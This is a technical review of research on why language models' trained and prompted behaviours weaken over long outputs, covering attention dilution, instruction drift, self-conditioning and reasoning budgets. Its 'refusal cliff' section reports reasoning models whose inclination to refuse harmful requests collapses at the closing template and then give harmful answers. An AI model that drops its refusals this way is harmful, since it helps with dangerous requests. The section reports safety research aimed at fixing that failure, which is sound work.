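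Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that if all attention scores stay within a fixed range, every token's weight must shrink in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of tokens, $n$, grows. They also showed that scores are bounded in this way in an ordinary Transformer with a finite vocabulary, so such thinning is eventually unavoidable. In a small model trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16, attention was sharp at the sizes used in training and spread out as the sets grew.

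The proof doesn't establish how soon this happens in practice, because that depends on the range of the scores. Veličković and colleagues measured that range in two of Google's Gemma models reading a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The gap between the highest and lowest score averaged 5.7 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.8 in the 7-billion-parameter one. With a gap of 5.7, no token among 4,000 can get more than about 7 per cent of the attention. But the widest gap in the smaller model was 14.8, and a token that scored that far above all the others would keep most of the attention until there were more than two million of them. Some attention heads could therefore keep most of their attention on one token through any realistic answer, while others spread theirs over many tokens within a page.

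The formula also changes if there are several relevant tokens. With $k$ of them, the total weight they receive is

$$\frac{k\,e^{\Delta}}{k\,e^{\Delta} + n}$$

If a model writes a marker every 100 tokens and attends to its earlier markers to write the next, the markers can keep the same share of attention as the answer grows. If each marker's attention score is 6 higher than other tokens', five markers among 500 other tokens get 80 per cent of the weight, and so do fifty among 5,000. A single instruction in the prompt isn't repeated, so its share shrinks as the answer gets longer.

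Dividing all scores by a number below one widens the gaps between them and so sharpens attention. Dividing by 0.72, for example, would turn an advantage of 6 into 8.3. But it also increases attention to an irrelevant token if that token has the highest score. Vasylenko and colleagues found that scaling the scores with length added to the benefit of dropout. On a task of learning from many examples at 512,000 tokens, a model with their improved dropout scored 68.0 without the scaling and 76.2 with it. This suggests that dilution and overfitting to length are at least partly separate problems.

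### Shrinking variation in attention outputs

Dilution also changes what the next layer receives. When attention is spread over many tokens, its output is close to their average, and an average over many tokens varies less than an average over a few. Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025), in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, measured this in the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B. For random tokens without position encoding, the standard deviation of one number in the output fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the length of the text. At that rate, going from 400 to 4,000 tokens would cut it by a factor of about 3.2. The standard deviation also fell as length grew for ordinary sentences with position encoding.

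An adapter's correction depends on its input, so inputs that vary less could weaken the correction or push it outside the range it was trained on. To see whether losing this variation does harm, Li, Boduljak and Zhou trained one-layer models on up to 16 items and tested them on up to 16,384. The order of the items didn't matter and the models had no position encoding, so unfamiliar positions could not affect the results. One task was to find the item with the highest value. They tried restoring the variation by normalising the attention output, sharpening the softmax, and doing both.

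| Accuracy by number of items | 16 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 99.6% | 93.7% | 78.0% | 44.2% | 20.8% |
| Normalised output | 99.6% | 94.8% | 81.0% | 49.2% | 22.6% |
| Sharpened softmax | 99.6% | 94.1% | 81.2% | 54.2% | 27.1% |
| Both | 99.7% | 95.1% | 84.0% | 58.9% | 30.4% |

Longer input alone therefore caused a severe decline, and the remedies reversed only a small part of it. Large models have many layers and have trained on far longer text, so their decline may be much smaller. The researchers measured the loss of variation in Llama but did not test whether it lowered Llama's accuracy.

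### Separating distance from competition

In ordinary text, distance and the number of competing tokens grow together. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split short problems into the evidence and the question, then inserted filler between them. The problems covered mathematics, general knowledge, code and adding up three numbers from a list of 50.

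The models were first asked to recite the evidence, to check that they could still find it. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recited the evidence word for word for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge questions. Its accuracy on these questions still fell by 24.2 percentage points.

In one control, the researchers put filler between the evidence and the question but blocked all attention to the filler. This increased the distance between the evidence and the question without adding competing tokens. In another, they put blank spaces before the evidence, which added competing tokens but kept that distance the same.

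| Filler of 30,000 tokens | Distance to evidence | Competing tokens | Largest drop, Llama | Largest drop, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked filler after the evidence | Longer | Unchanged | 50 points | 34 points |
| Spaces before the evidence | Unchanged | More | 20 points | 17 points |

Each change did harm on its own, and distance apparently did more. Blocking the filler did not reliably help. On the code task, Llama lost 50 points with the filler blocked and 19.4 with visible spaces in the same place. Perhaps a large empty gap is itself unlike the model's training data, in which case the first row overstates the effect of distance.

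The effect can start well inside the context window. With 3,750 tokens of blocked filler, Llama lost about 11 points on both general knowledge and adding numbers, but less than 2 points on school mathematics. Larger commercial models held up better. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added the numbers perfectly with 30,000 spaces in between. Both models are now old, and current models may lose less.

Du and colleagues also had Mistral recite the evidence and then solve the problem from the recitation alone. On school mathematics with 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised accuracy from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent, close to the level without filler. Much of the loss therefore came from solving the problem with the long text still in context.

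The experiment measured problem-solving with longer inputs, so it did not test whether a trained habit fades in longer answers. It also tested only models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Running the blocked-filler test on the matching base models would show whether that fine-tuning made the models more sensitive to distance.

### Attention to a system prompt in dialogue

Attention to an instruction falls over a long conversation, but it may not fall much within a single reply. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chat model talk to each other. Each copy had its own system prompt, a hidden instruction at the start of the conversation, such as "always reply in French". At each round, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question and scored the reply with a program. Across 200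 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own instruction less and less over eight rounds. It also began to follow the other copy's instruction, so it was partly imitating the preceding text.

To look for a cause, they tracked how much attention one head in the smaller LLaMA2-7B gave to the system prompt. The share dropped sharply whenever the other speaker took a turn, but stayed almost flat while the LLM wrote its own reply. If the drop came simply from attention being spread over more text, the share would have fallen with every token. In their simplified mathematical model, the vectors for the LLM's own words stay in the same narrow region as those for the prompt, while another speaker's words can lie outside it.

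The flat stretches within turns are evidence against dilution as a cause of fading, because a long answer is a single turn. However, they come from one attention head in 12 conversations, and the model's context window was only 4,096 tokens. If these conversations also had eight rounds, or 16 turns, the turns averaged at most 256 tokens, which is too short to show what happens 3,000 tokens into an answer.

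Li, Liu and colleagues then raised the system prompt's share of attention from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1. With $k = 0.5$, for example, a share of 4 per cent becomes 20 per cent. The model followed its instruction better but lost some general knowledge. The improvement fits the idea that weakening attention caused the drift, but extra attention to an instruction might help whatever the cause. Repeating the system prompt worked better in the later rounds, with a similar loss of general knowledge.

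*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) analyses a less favourable case, in which the prompt's share of attention falls as $1/t$ and its influence fades too. In Pythia-160m, a small open model, mildly boosting the prompt's attention scores slowed this loss of influence but raised perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by 2.6 per cent. Boosting the first tokens after the prompt also slowed the loss, because those tokens already carried some of the prompt's influence. The start of an answer can therefore pass an instruction's influence on to later text. The continuations in this test were unrelated to the prompt, so some loss of influence was appropriate. In an answer to a real request, the text itself would continue to carry information about the prompt.

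### Do trained behaviours need the prompt?

A model doesn't need to attend to an instruction to produce a behaviour stored in its weights. If it has learnt to end each paragraph with a source, it can do so even when the prompt doesn't mention sources. Attention dilution should therefore weaken prompted behaviours more than trained ones, which is the main objection to using it to explain why fine-tuned behaviours fade.

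Existing results don't settle the matter. Anil and colleagues rephrased parity as a story about coin flips and put a few short worked examples in the prompt. Without any fine-tuning, the largest LaMDA model could then follow up to 20 flips with considerable accuracy. Fine-tuning without examples in the prompt made the model worse at the longer lengths. On a second task, which the model could not do well beforehand, examples in the prompt gave no such advantage.

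The prompt-only adapter that Lanpouthakoun and colleagues trained on long texts also fits poorly with a simple dilution account. It still worked in long answers, where it should have failed if dilution quickly removed every effect that depends on the prompt.

A fairer test would train a behaviour into one copy of a model and instruct another copy to show the same behaviour. *Prompt Baking* (2024) offers a way to do this by training a prompt's effect into the weights, and reports that accuracy on unrelated benchmarks fell by at most 3.4 per cent. If the prompted copy lost the behaviour faster in long answers, the objection would hold, but nobody appears to have published that comparison.

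Even a behaviour stored in the weights depends partly on attention. To add a source at the end of a paragraph, the model must recognise that the paragraph is ending, and that cue competes for attention with all the earlier text, however close it is. If the cue has an advantage of 6, its weight would fall from 45 to 7 per cent, as a distant instruction's would, but with an advantage of 12 it would still be 97 per cent against 5,000 competitors. Trained behaviours that rely on strong local cues should therefore be much less likely to fade than those that need something from the prompt.

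| Trained behaviour | What the model needs late in the answer | Expected risk from dilution |
|---|---|---|
| Formal tone | Recent sentences | Low |
| Marker in every paragraph | Paragraph endings and earlier markers | Low while the markers continue |
| Citing documents supplied by the user | The right passage in the prompt | High |
| Obeying a system prompt | The instruction | High, unless the answer repeats it |
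| Closing report on a task | The request and a record of the work | High |

These ratings follow from the mechanism, but no experiment has compared the five. A trained habit of leaving something out is harder to rate, because an answer that follows it contains no visible reminder of the habit.

Obeying a system prompt belongs in the table because it is a trained behaviour. Base models continue text, and fine-tuning teaches them to treat instructions as binding. When a chat model stops following its system prompt, the instruction may be receiving less attention, or the trained tendency to obey may have weakened. Repeating the instruction late in the answer could help distinguish these causes. If the model obeys again, the original instruction was probably receiving too little attention. If it doesn't, more attention to the prompt is unlikely to be enough to restore obedience.

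## How the next-token distribution drifts as an answer grows

Suppose a model is fine-tuned to end every entry in a list with a source. It gives the word "Source" a probability of 0.95 at the end of the fourth entry, but 0.80 at the end of the fortieth. The same word should come next in both places, so the probability has fallen only because more text comes before it. Drift here means that the next-token distribution varies with the length of the preceding text where it should not.

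Unfamiliar distances and attention dilution could both cause drift, but an experimenter can measure it from the model's probabilities alone. Late in a long answer, the model has written most of the preceding text itself, so its predictions may drift because of that text's length or its content.

### Predicting a mean and predicting a length

Research on length has mostly examined how models process their input, such as how they encode position. Du, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Short Alignment for Effective Long-Context Modeling in LLMs*, looked at the output instead. They trained small Transformers to read a string of zeros and ones and predict its mean in one task and its length in another. The training strings had 1 to 10 digits, and the test strings had up to 50.

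In the length task, the error rose steeply beyond 10 digits, whichever position encoding the model used. In the mean task, a model without position encoding did almost as well on 50 digits as on 10. Its squared error was about 0.00001, compared with 0.005 for always guessing 0.5. The models failed at a third task, adding up the digits, in the same way as they did at the length task.

All three tasks require reading the whole string, so the amount of reading can't explain the difference. Du, Huang and colleagues point to the range of correct answers as the explanation. A mean always lies between 0 and 1, but the length of a 30-digit string is 30, a number the model never had to produce in training.

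They support this with a proof about a simplified Transformer whose attention takes plain averages. This model can compute a mean at any length, but it can't count. After training on lengths of 1 to 10, its best strategy in the length task is to always answer 5.5, which gives a squared error of $(50 - 5.5)^2 \approx 1{,}980$ at 50 digits. However, the model already has a squared error of about 20 at 10 digits, so the proof doesn't fully explain why the real models failed only on longer strings.

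To test the explanation more directly, the researchers trained models to predict a function of the length, then reversed the function to recover the length. They call this output reparameterisation.

| Number the model predicts for length $x$ | Values for 1–10 digits | Values for 11–50 digits |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 to 10 | 11 to 50 |
| $\sqrt{x}$ | 1 to 3.16 | 3.32 to 7.07 |
| $\log x$ | 0 to 2.30 | 2.40 to 3.91 |
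| $1/\sqrt{x}$ | 1 to 0.32 | 0.30 to 0.14 |

All three functions reduced the error on longer strings, and with $1/\sqrt{x}$ the predictions were nearly perfect up to 35 digits. The strings were the same as before, so the form of the output must have caused part of the failure. $1/\sqrt{x}$ may also be easier for attention to compute, since one token's share of evenly spread attention shrinks with length in a similar way.

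If language models behave similarly, a marker that stays the same in every paragraph should carry over to long answers better than a running word count, which needs larger and larger numbers. But this is only an analogy, because the small models read a string and gave one answer instead of writing text.

### Measuring misalignment in ordinary text

No formula gives the correct next-token distribution for every length of text, so Du, Huang and colleagues compare a language model with itself. The model predicts the next token from the last $l_1$ tokens of a text, then again from the last $l_2$ tokens. If the lengths are similar, the model sees nearly the same text both times, and its two predictions $P$ and $Q$ should be close. The researchers score the pair by their symmetric cross-entropy:

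$$S(P, Q) = -\sum_v \big( Q(v) \log P(v) + P(v) \log Q(v) \big)$$

The long-short misalignment is the average of $S$ over many texts and pairs of lengths, with both lengths between half the training length and the full length.

The score also depends on how uncertain the predictions are. With $H$ for entropy and $D$ for the KL divergence, it splits into four parts:

$$S(P, Q) = H(P) + H(Q) + D(P \,\|\, Q) + D(Q \,\|\, P)$$

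The earlier example compared a prediction of 0.9 and 0.1 for two candidate tokens with a prediction of 0.5 for each. The divergences were 0.37 and 0.51, and the entropies are 0.33 and 0.69, so the misalignment score, the sum of all four, is 1.90. Two identical predictions would still score 1.39 if both gave each token 0.5, and 0.65 if both gave the tokens 0.9 and 0.1. A low misalignment score can therefore come from confident predictions as well as consistent ones. The two divergences alone would be a cleaner measure of drift.

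Across seven models, misalignment correlated at −0.85 with scores on LongBench-E, a benchmark of tasks with long inputs. Training loss correlated less strongly, at −0.55. Du, Huang and colleagues don't claim that misalignment causes the low scores, and seven models is a small sample. Two of the models had the same misalignment, 2.8, but scored 9.2 and 24.2.

The researchers also prove a limit on the prediction error at a length beyond training, again for a simplified Transformer:

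$$\text{error} \le C_1 \times \text{misalignment} + C_2 \times \text{training loss} + C_0$$

The proof shortens the long text step by step until it reaches the training length, and adds up the changes in prediction at each step. With $N$ steps, $C_2$ is about $N + 2$ and $C_1$ is about $N(N + 2)$. Going from two steps to twenty raises $C_2$ from about 4 to 22 and $C_1$ from about 8 to 440, so misalignment matters more as the text grows.

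The proof assumes that cutting off the beginning of a text never changes the correct next token. That is often false for an answer to a user, because the beginning contains the request. If the prompt asks for French and the prompt is cut, a change in the prediction may be appropriate. To measure drift in a trained behaviour, an experimenter would need to keep the prompt and remove part of the answer.

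### Penalising misalignment in training

Du, Huang and colleagues then add the misalignment $M$ to the ordinary training loss, with a weight $\alpha$:

$$L^* = L + \alpha M$$

With a training length of 4,096 tokens, the method might take a text of 5,096 tokens and run the model on the first 4,096 and the last 4,096. Where the two runs overlap, the model predicts each token twice, once with 1,000 more tokens before it. The penalty compares the two predictions wherever both runs have at least half the training length of text before that token. Both runs also contribute to the ordinary loss, so each training step takes only 3 to 5 per cent longer.

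The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on books for 200 steps, using an existing method to extend its context window, and then tested it on longer texts.

| Weight $\alpha$ | LongBench-E score (higher is better) | Perplexity on 8,192 tokens (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.7 | 6.12 |
| 0.1 | 26.6 | 5.88 |
| 0.3 | 27.1 | 5.98 |
| 0.5 | 24.7 | 6.54 |
| 1.0 | 19.9 | 12.92 |

A small weight improved results modestly, but a large one made them considerably worse. On a second collection of books, a weight of 0.1 raised the benchmark score from 22.5 to 25.3 and hardly changed perplexity. The gains remained when the researchers shortened training to offset the extra computation.

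A penalty of this kind might teach a model to ignore distant text altogether. To check, the researchers hid facts at different depths in inputs of 16,000 tokens. When the fact was at the beginning, accuracy was 73 per cent with the penalty and 75 per cent without it. When the fact was halfway through, the penalty raised accuracy from 30 to 38 per cent. In another experiment, however, the two texts could differ in length by up to the full training length, and the benchmark score fell from 25.8 to 19.1. Forcing agreement between texts of very different lengths evidently removes some of the influence that distant text should have.

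These tests measured understanding of long inputs, so they don't show whether a fine-tuned format would last longer in the model's own answers.

### Self-conditioning

When a model generates text, its earlier output influences what it writes next, which is called self-conditioning. A small change in one prediction can therefore alter every later one. For example, if the model leaves out a source at entry 12, it writes entry 13 from a context that includes an entry without a source.

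In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied how models' own mistakes affect their later answers in long tasks made of simple steps. They gave the models the plan and knowledge they needed, so the models only had to carry out the steps. The models became more likely to make mistakes when the context contained their own mistakes from earlier turns. The researchers conclude that difficulty with long contexts can't be the only reason models fail at long tasks. Larger models were no less affected, but letting models think before answering reduced the effect.

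A mistake in a task is not the same as a lapse in a fine-tuned format, but the same feedback could affect both. Let $a$ be the chance that a paragraph keeps to the format if the previous one did, and $b$ the chance if the previous one did not. If only the previous paragraph matters, the share of paragraphs that keep to the format settles at

$$\frac{b}{1 - a + b}$$

The earlier illustration of a format that disappears over fifty paragraphs assumed $a$ = 98 per cent and no return after a lapse. Other values of $b$ give very different results, starting from an opening that keeps to the format:

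| Chance of returning after a lapse, $b$ | Rate five paragraphs later | Rate fifty paragraphs later |
|---|---|---|
| 98% (lapses have no influence) | 98% | 98% |
| 50% | 96% | 96% |
| 10% | 92% | 83% |
| 0% | 90% | 36% |

Self-conditioning causes a large decline only if the model rarely recovers, but the agent in McMillan's coding sessions often recovered after its first omission.

This calculation doesn't include the length of the training answers. The decline begins with the first lapse, whether at token 200 or token 2,000. Short training answers could still contribute indirectly, because if they all follow the format perfectly, the model is never trained to return to it after a lapse. Qi and colleagues' safety recovery examples provided that training for refusals.

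### Rules to add and rules to leave out

When a model follows a rule to add a phrase, the phrase stays in the text and can influence later predictions, whereas following a rule to avoid a phrase leaves no such obvious trace. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, compared the two kinds of rule in simulated conversations about a computer fault. All the rules came from the context, so the results concern prompted rather than fine-tuned behaviour.

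At the second turn, the model read a policy file with three rules to add something and five to leave something out. At a chosen turn between 5 and 25, it had to write a detailed report on the fault, and a program checked the report against every rule. The study covered 12 models and 4,416 trials, but Gamage has results for individual rules at every depth for only four models. Without extra material in the context, compliance changed as follows between turn 5 and turn 25:

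| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with a status label | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| End with an audit tag | 100% → 100% | 43% → 87% | 47% → 33% | 100% → 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 77% → 63% | 60% → 10% | 100% → 100% |
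| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% |
| No headers | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% |
| No "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

The contrast in the title comes mainly from one rule, the ban on bullet points, which Mistral and Qwen stopped following. Mistral also used more code blocks, but most of the other bans held. Gemma followed every rule. Each percentage comes from about 30 trials, so differences of a few points mean little.

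The scoring also makes bans harder to satisfy. A report needs the incident number only once, but a single bullet point breaks the ban on bullet points, and longer reports have more chances to include one. Gamage did not adjust for the length of the reports, so a change in length could have changed compliance by itself.

Gamage favours attention dilution as the explanation for the decline, but acknowledges that he can't separate it from self-reinforcement, in which the model copies the labels and numbers in its earlier replies. The model can copy its lapses too, since a bullet list at turn 10 is still in the context at turn 16.

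His main argument against self-reinforcement as a full explanation is that some additions were unreliable early on, whereas if copying sustained them, compliance should have been high from turn 5. But a model can only copy what it has already written, and at turn 5 it has written little. Nemotron's rise from 37 to 100 per cent on the incident number is roughly what copying would produce.

Other results suggest that copying isn't the only cause. In half of the comparison, Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens. At turn 5, this lowered Qwen's compliance with the ban on bullet points from 60 to 10 per cent, although the model had only a few of its own replies to copy. For two other models, he also tried neutral descriptions that were at least as long. These produced 38 per cent of the tool descriptions' effect on overall rule-breaking in Gemini 2.5 Flash and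 none of it in Llama 3.3 70B. The number of competing tokens can't explain why the tool descriptions had a larger effect, so simple dilution doesn't fit either.

He proposes replacing the model's earlier replies with ones that follow every rule. If the bans still failed late in the conversation, the model's earlier lapses could not be the cause.

### Personas in long simulations

Fine-tuned personas held up better than prompted ones in a study of simulated public meetings. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) fine-tuned three models of 70 to 120 billion parameters on transcripts from an appeals court, a school board and a district council. The models learnt to speak as particular judges, board members and councillors. Both the fine-tuned models and the originals received the same kind of detailed prompt, with a description of the person and sample remarks, so the study compares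 prompting alone with prompting plus fine-tuning.

A classifier then guessed which person each simulated remark belonged to. Merrill and Srivastava compared its accuracy on the first and last tenths of each simulation. Ignoring direction, accuracy changed by an average of 0.128 for prompted personas and 0.080 for fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning reduced the change in 12 of 18 matched comparisons.

The differences were biggest in the court hearings, where accuracy for GPT-OSS-120B dropped by 0.383 with prompting alone and by 0.034 after fine-tuning. For Qwen-2.5-72B, it dropped by 0.353 with prompting alone but rose by 0.109 after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned personas often became more recognisable as the simulation went on. But in one version of the training, Llama-3.1-70B drifted slightly more after fine-tuning, averaged over the three settings. Results were also mixed for how often a remark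 could pass for the target speaker's own.

The researchers suggest that the later turns were closer to the training data, because each training example placed a remark after earlier dialogue, while a simulation begins with almost none. This would also explain why a fine-tuned persona could strengthen without further training.

The simulations kept only the latest 1,024 tokens of dialogue, the same limit as in training, so the experiment doesn't test lengths beyond the training range. It is still useful for studying self-conditioning, because after the first 1,024 tokens the history stopped growing while the models kept replacing it with their own words. The fine-tuned personas mostly survived, so a model's trained behaviour doesn't necessarily weaken when the model conditions on its own output. This result calls for some caution because meetings open with introductions and end with votes,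 and some of these remarks may be easier to attribute than others.

Gamage's results seem to show the opposite, but the rules that failed were bans given in the prompt of a growing conversation, while the personas were styles learned in training and used in a conversation of limited length. Any of these differences could matter, and only an experiment that varied them one at a time could show which does.

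### The refusal cliff

Some behaviours fail suddenly. Reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning before their visible answer, and some then help with requests they should refuse. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on 256 examples to estimate from a model's hidden state whether it would refuse. The probe was over 95 per cent accurate on new examples, and the researchers then applied it at every position in the reasoning.

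In poorly aligned models, the refusal score rose to a plateau about as high as in better-aligned models. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, a fixed template that closes the reasoning and introduces the answer. Better-aligned models such as Phi-4-Reasoning showed little or no drop. If the probe is right, the inclination to refuse lasted through the whole chain of reasoning and disappeared at the template, which doesn't fit a gradual loss with length.

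The template determined where the drop occurred, but the length of the reasoning before it had some effect on the drop's size. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and inserted the closing template early, the drop was smaller and the model refused more often.

The probe may not have measured an intention to refuse. Its examples of refusals came from harmful requests and its other examples from ordinary conversations, so it could have learnt to recognise harmful topics instead. In that case, the plateau shows only that the model still represented the request as harmful. The probe also learnt only from hidden states at the final token, so its readings in the middle of the reasoning may be less reliable.

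Such a cliff can look like gradual fading if an experimenter averages scores across answers at each token position. Suppose the reasoning is equally likely to end anywhere between tokens 1,000 and 5,000, and the score always drops from 0.9 to 0.2 when it ends. The average would fall steadily from 0.9 at token 1,000 to 0.2 at token 5,000, even though no single answer weakened gradually. Yin and colleagues avoided this by expressing each position as a percentage of the total length, which lined up the endings.

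They also used the drop to choose training data. From 40,000 safety examples, they selected the 700 for which the model's refusal score fell furthest from its plateau. They then fine-tuned two models that had learnt to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

| Rate of harmful answers | Before | All 40,000 examples | 700 selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, direct requests | 32.0% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
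| Llama 8B, disguised requests | 19.0% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| Qwen 7B, direct requests | 31.2% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 7B, disguised requests | 38.0% | 1.0% | 6.0% |

Training on the 700 examples produced most of the improvement and reduced general ability less. The Qwen model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by 0.7 points instead of 2.5. This fits the idea that these models could already detect harmful requests and needed only a little training to act on that. The main comparison has no randomly chosen set of 700 examples, so it is unclear how much the selection mattered.

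### Visible traces and restraint

Because of self-conditioning, trained behaviours that leave visible traces should last longer than behaviours of restraint, if the model starts out equally reliable at both. Every marker a model writes is an example it can copy later in the answer. Avoiding a word adds no comparable example, because most passages lack the word anyway. If the model slips and uses the word, the slip stays in the context and can make another more likely.

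Mistral's results fit this prediction, since it kept making its additions but stopped following its bans on bullet points and code blocks. Nemotron's additions became more reliable as the conversation went on. The fine-tuned personas, whose style is visible in every remark, often became more recognisable.

Other results don't fit. The model obeyed the bans on "however" and on the first person in at least 90 per cent of trials, even at turn 25 with the extra tool descriptions. The policy's rule on bullet points also required numbered lists instead, so following it left a visible trace, but the model broke this rule most often. The code comment in McMillan's experiment also left a trace each time, but still became less frequent.

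The strength of the model's existing habits may explain these results better. A detailed technical report makes bullet points and code blocks much more likely but has little effect on how often a model writes "however". A model trained to avoid something would then fail mainly where it already had a strong tendency to do it, regardless of what traces the avoidance leaves in the text. Avoidance can also leave visible traces, since several pages of plain prose make more plain prose likely.

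A fair test of whether traces of a behaviour in the earlier text help sustain it would compare two equally well-learned behaviours. One copy of a model could learn from short answers to add an unusual word to every paragraph, and another to avoid a word that the base model uses about once a paragraph. Training would continue until both succeeded equally often at lengths covered by the training responses. Each copy would then continue long answers, some without lapses and others with lapses added by hand. If traces matter, earlier text without lapses should help the first copy keep adding its word more than it helps the second keep avoiding its word.

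## Reasoning and agents run past their training budget

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, developers set a token budget for every attempt, so the trained lengths have a known upper limit. They can then give the finished model a larger budget and see whether it solves more problems, which researchers call extrapolation. These experiments are close to a large-scale test of answers longer than those in training. But researchers score only whether the final answer is correct, so the results are indirect evidence about whether formats, refusals and other trained behaviours last.

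Many models gain little from the extra tokens. *e3* (Setlur, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested several open reasoning models on AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition. The models could use up to 32,000 tokens per answer, about 1.5 to 2 times their training budgets, but their accuracy hardly rose between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens.

### Why short budgets discourage exploration

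Setlur and colleagues explain the plateau with a simplified model of reasoning. An attempt consists of up to $k$ guesses, each wrong with probability $p$, and the model recognises a correct answer as soon as it writes one. If the guesses are independent, the whole attempt fails with probability

$$p^k$$

With $p = 0.9$, one guess succeeds 10 per cent of the time, ten guesses 65 per cent and twenty guesses 88 per cent. Training can improve the individual guesses or teach the model to keep guessing. A larger budget helps mainly in the second case.

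Reinforcement learning can teach a model to keep going because it also trains on failed attempts. When an attempt ends in a wrong answer, the update lowers the probability of every token in it, including the end-of-sequence token. Some of that probability moves to continuations such as "Wait", after which the model checks its work and tries again. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers instead reinforces stopping at the lengths in the data. To test this, the researchers removed the updates from failed attempts. On Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, answers stopped getting longer. On mathematics problems, answers more often ended in repeated text.

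A budget that is too small has the opposite effect. Suppose a hard problem usually takes 10,000 tokens to solve and the budget is 8,000. Attempts on the right track run out of tokens and get no reward, so training makes long searches less likely. Only quick guesses that happen to be right are rewarded, so the model learns to commit to an answer early.

The researchers saw this when they trained a model on easy mathematics problems with budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. Training at 4,000 gave the best score when the test also allowed 4,000, but that model gained nothing when the test limit rose from 8,000 to 32,000. The model trained at 16,000 scored lower on a 16,000-token test than the one trained at 8,000, because learning from very long attempts is noisy. Adding harder problems to training at 8,000 also made results worse. The model trained only on easy problems did best on AIME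 2025 with 32,000 tokens, even though AIME problems resemble the hard ones.

Extra guesses also help only if a model can tell which guess is right. Llama-3.2-3B can check a Countdown equation more reliably than it can find one. After training on Countdown with budgets of 512 to 1,024 tokens, it kept improving when allowed 8 to 16 times as many tokens. On multiplication, which it checks poorly, a 16-fold increase raised accuracy by at most 2 points. After the researchers fine-tuned it on multiplications that included checking steps and then repeated the reinforcement learning, it benefited from larger budgets.

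### Matching the budget to the difficulty

The e3 recipe raises the budget and the difficulty together. At each stage, developers choose the smallest budget $B$ at which doubling the tokens would bring only a small improvement:

$$J(2B) \le \kappa\, J(B)$$

Here $J$ is the model's accuracy on that stage's problems at the start of the stage, and $\kappa$ is a tolerance, which Setlur and colleagues set to 1.2. Suppose a model solves 30 per cent of the problems with 4,000 tokens, 40 per cent with 8,000 and 44 per cent with 16,000. Going from 4,000 to 8,000 multiplies accuracy by 1.33, which is above 1.2, so 4,000 is too small. Going from 8,000 to 16,000 multiplies it by only 1.1, so the rule selects 8,000. At that budget, most attempts can finish, and a somewhat longer search still improves accuracy.

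They applied the recipe to Qwen3-1.7B, training first on easy problems with a budget of 8,000 tokens, then on medium and hard ones with 16,000. The resulting model kept improving when the test budget rose to 32,000. It solved 43.8 per cent of AIME 2025 problems in a single attempt, compared with 35.5 per cent for the original model. On HMMT 2025, another school competition, the score rose from 22.2 to 24.7 per cent. The e3 model also made better use of extra tokens than a method that appends "Wait" each time a model tries to stop, so forcing a model to continue works less well than training it to search.

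The chance of solving an AIME problem at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 65.2 to 67.2 per cent, a gain of less than one problem in a set of 30. Most of the improvement in single attempts could therefore have come from solving the same problems more reliably, though the researchers take the rise as evidence that the model learnt to find new solutions.

The 32,000-token test is also limited as evidence about unfamiliar lengths. Setlur and colleagues mention that Qwen3 models had already been post-trained with outputs of up to 32,000 tokens, so the test exceeded the budget of the latest training stage but not the lengths used in earlier fine-tuning.

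### POLARIS and the limits of position encoding

An, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *POLARIS*, trained Qwen3-4B with budgets larger than its pretraining context length, which they report as 32,000 tokens. They set the budget at 40,000 tokens, then 48,000 and finally 52,000, over 700 training steps that took ten days on 32 GPUs. Fewer than 10 per cent of attempts reached the limit, so the model had little training at the longest lengths.

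The researchers then generated 32 solutions to each of 60 AIME problems and grouped them by length. Only 26 per cent of solutions longer than 32,000 tokens were correct. Hard problems tend to produce long solutions, so this figure alone doesn't show that length caused the errors.

A change to the position encoding is more informative. YaRN, a method for extending context windows, slows some of the rotations in rotary encoding. An and colleagues used a factor of 1.5, so the slowest pairs turn as far over 48,000 tokens as they did over 32,000 before. They applied YaRN only when generating answers, without further training, and accuracy on solutions beyond 32,000 tokens rose from 26 to over 50 per cent. The problems and the weights were the same, so the problems' difficulty can't fully explain the original low score.

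The change might also have affected which problems had such long solutions. Accuracy over all solutions avoids that difficulty and supports the same conclusion. It levelled off after a limit of 64,000 tokens without YaRN, but kept rising as the limit approached 96,000 with YaRN, with most of the gains on harder problems.

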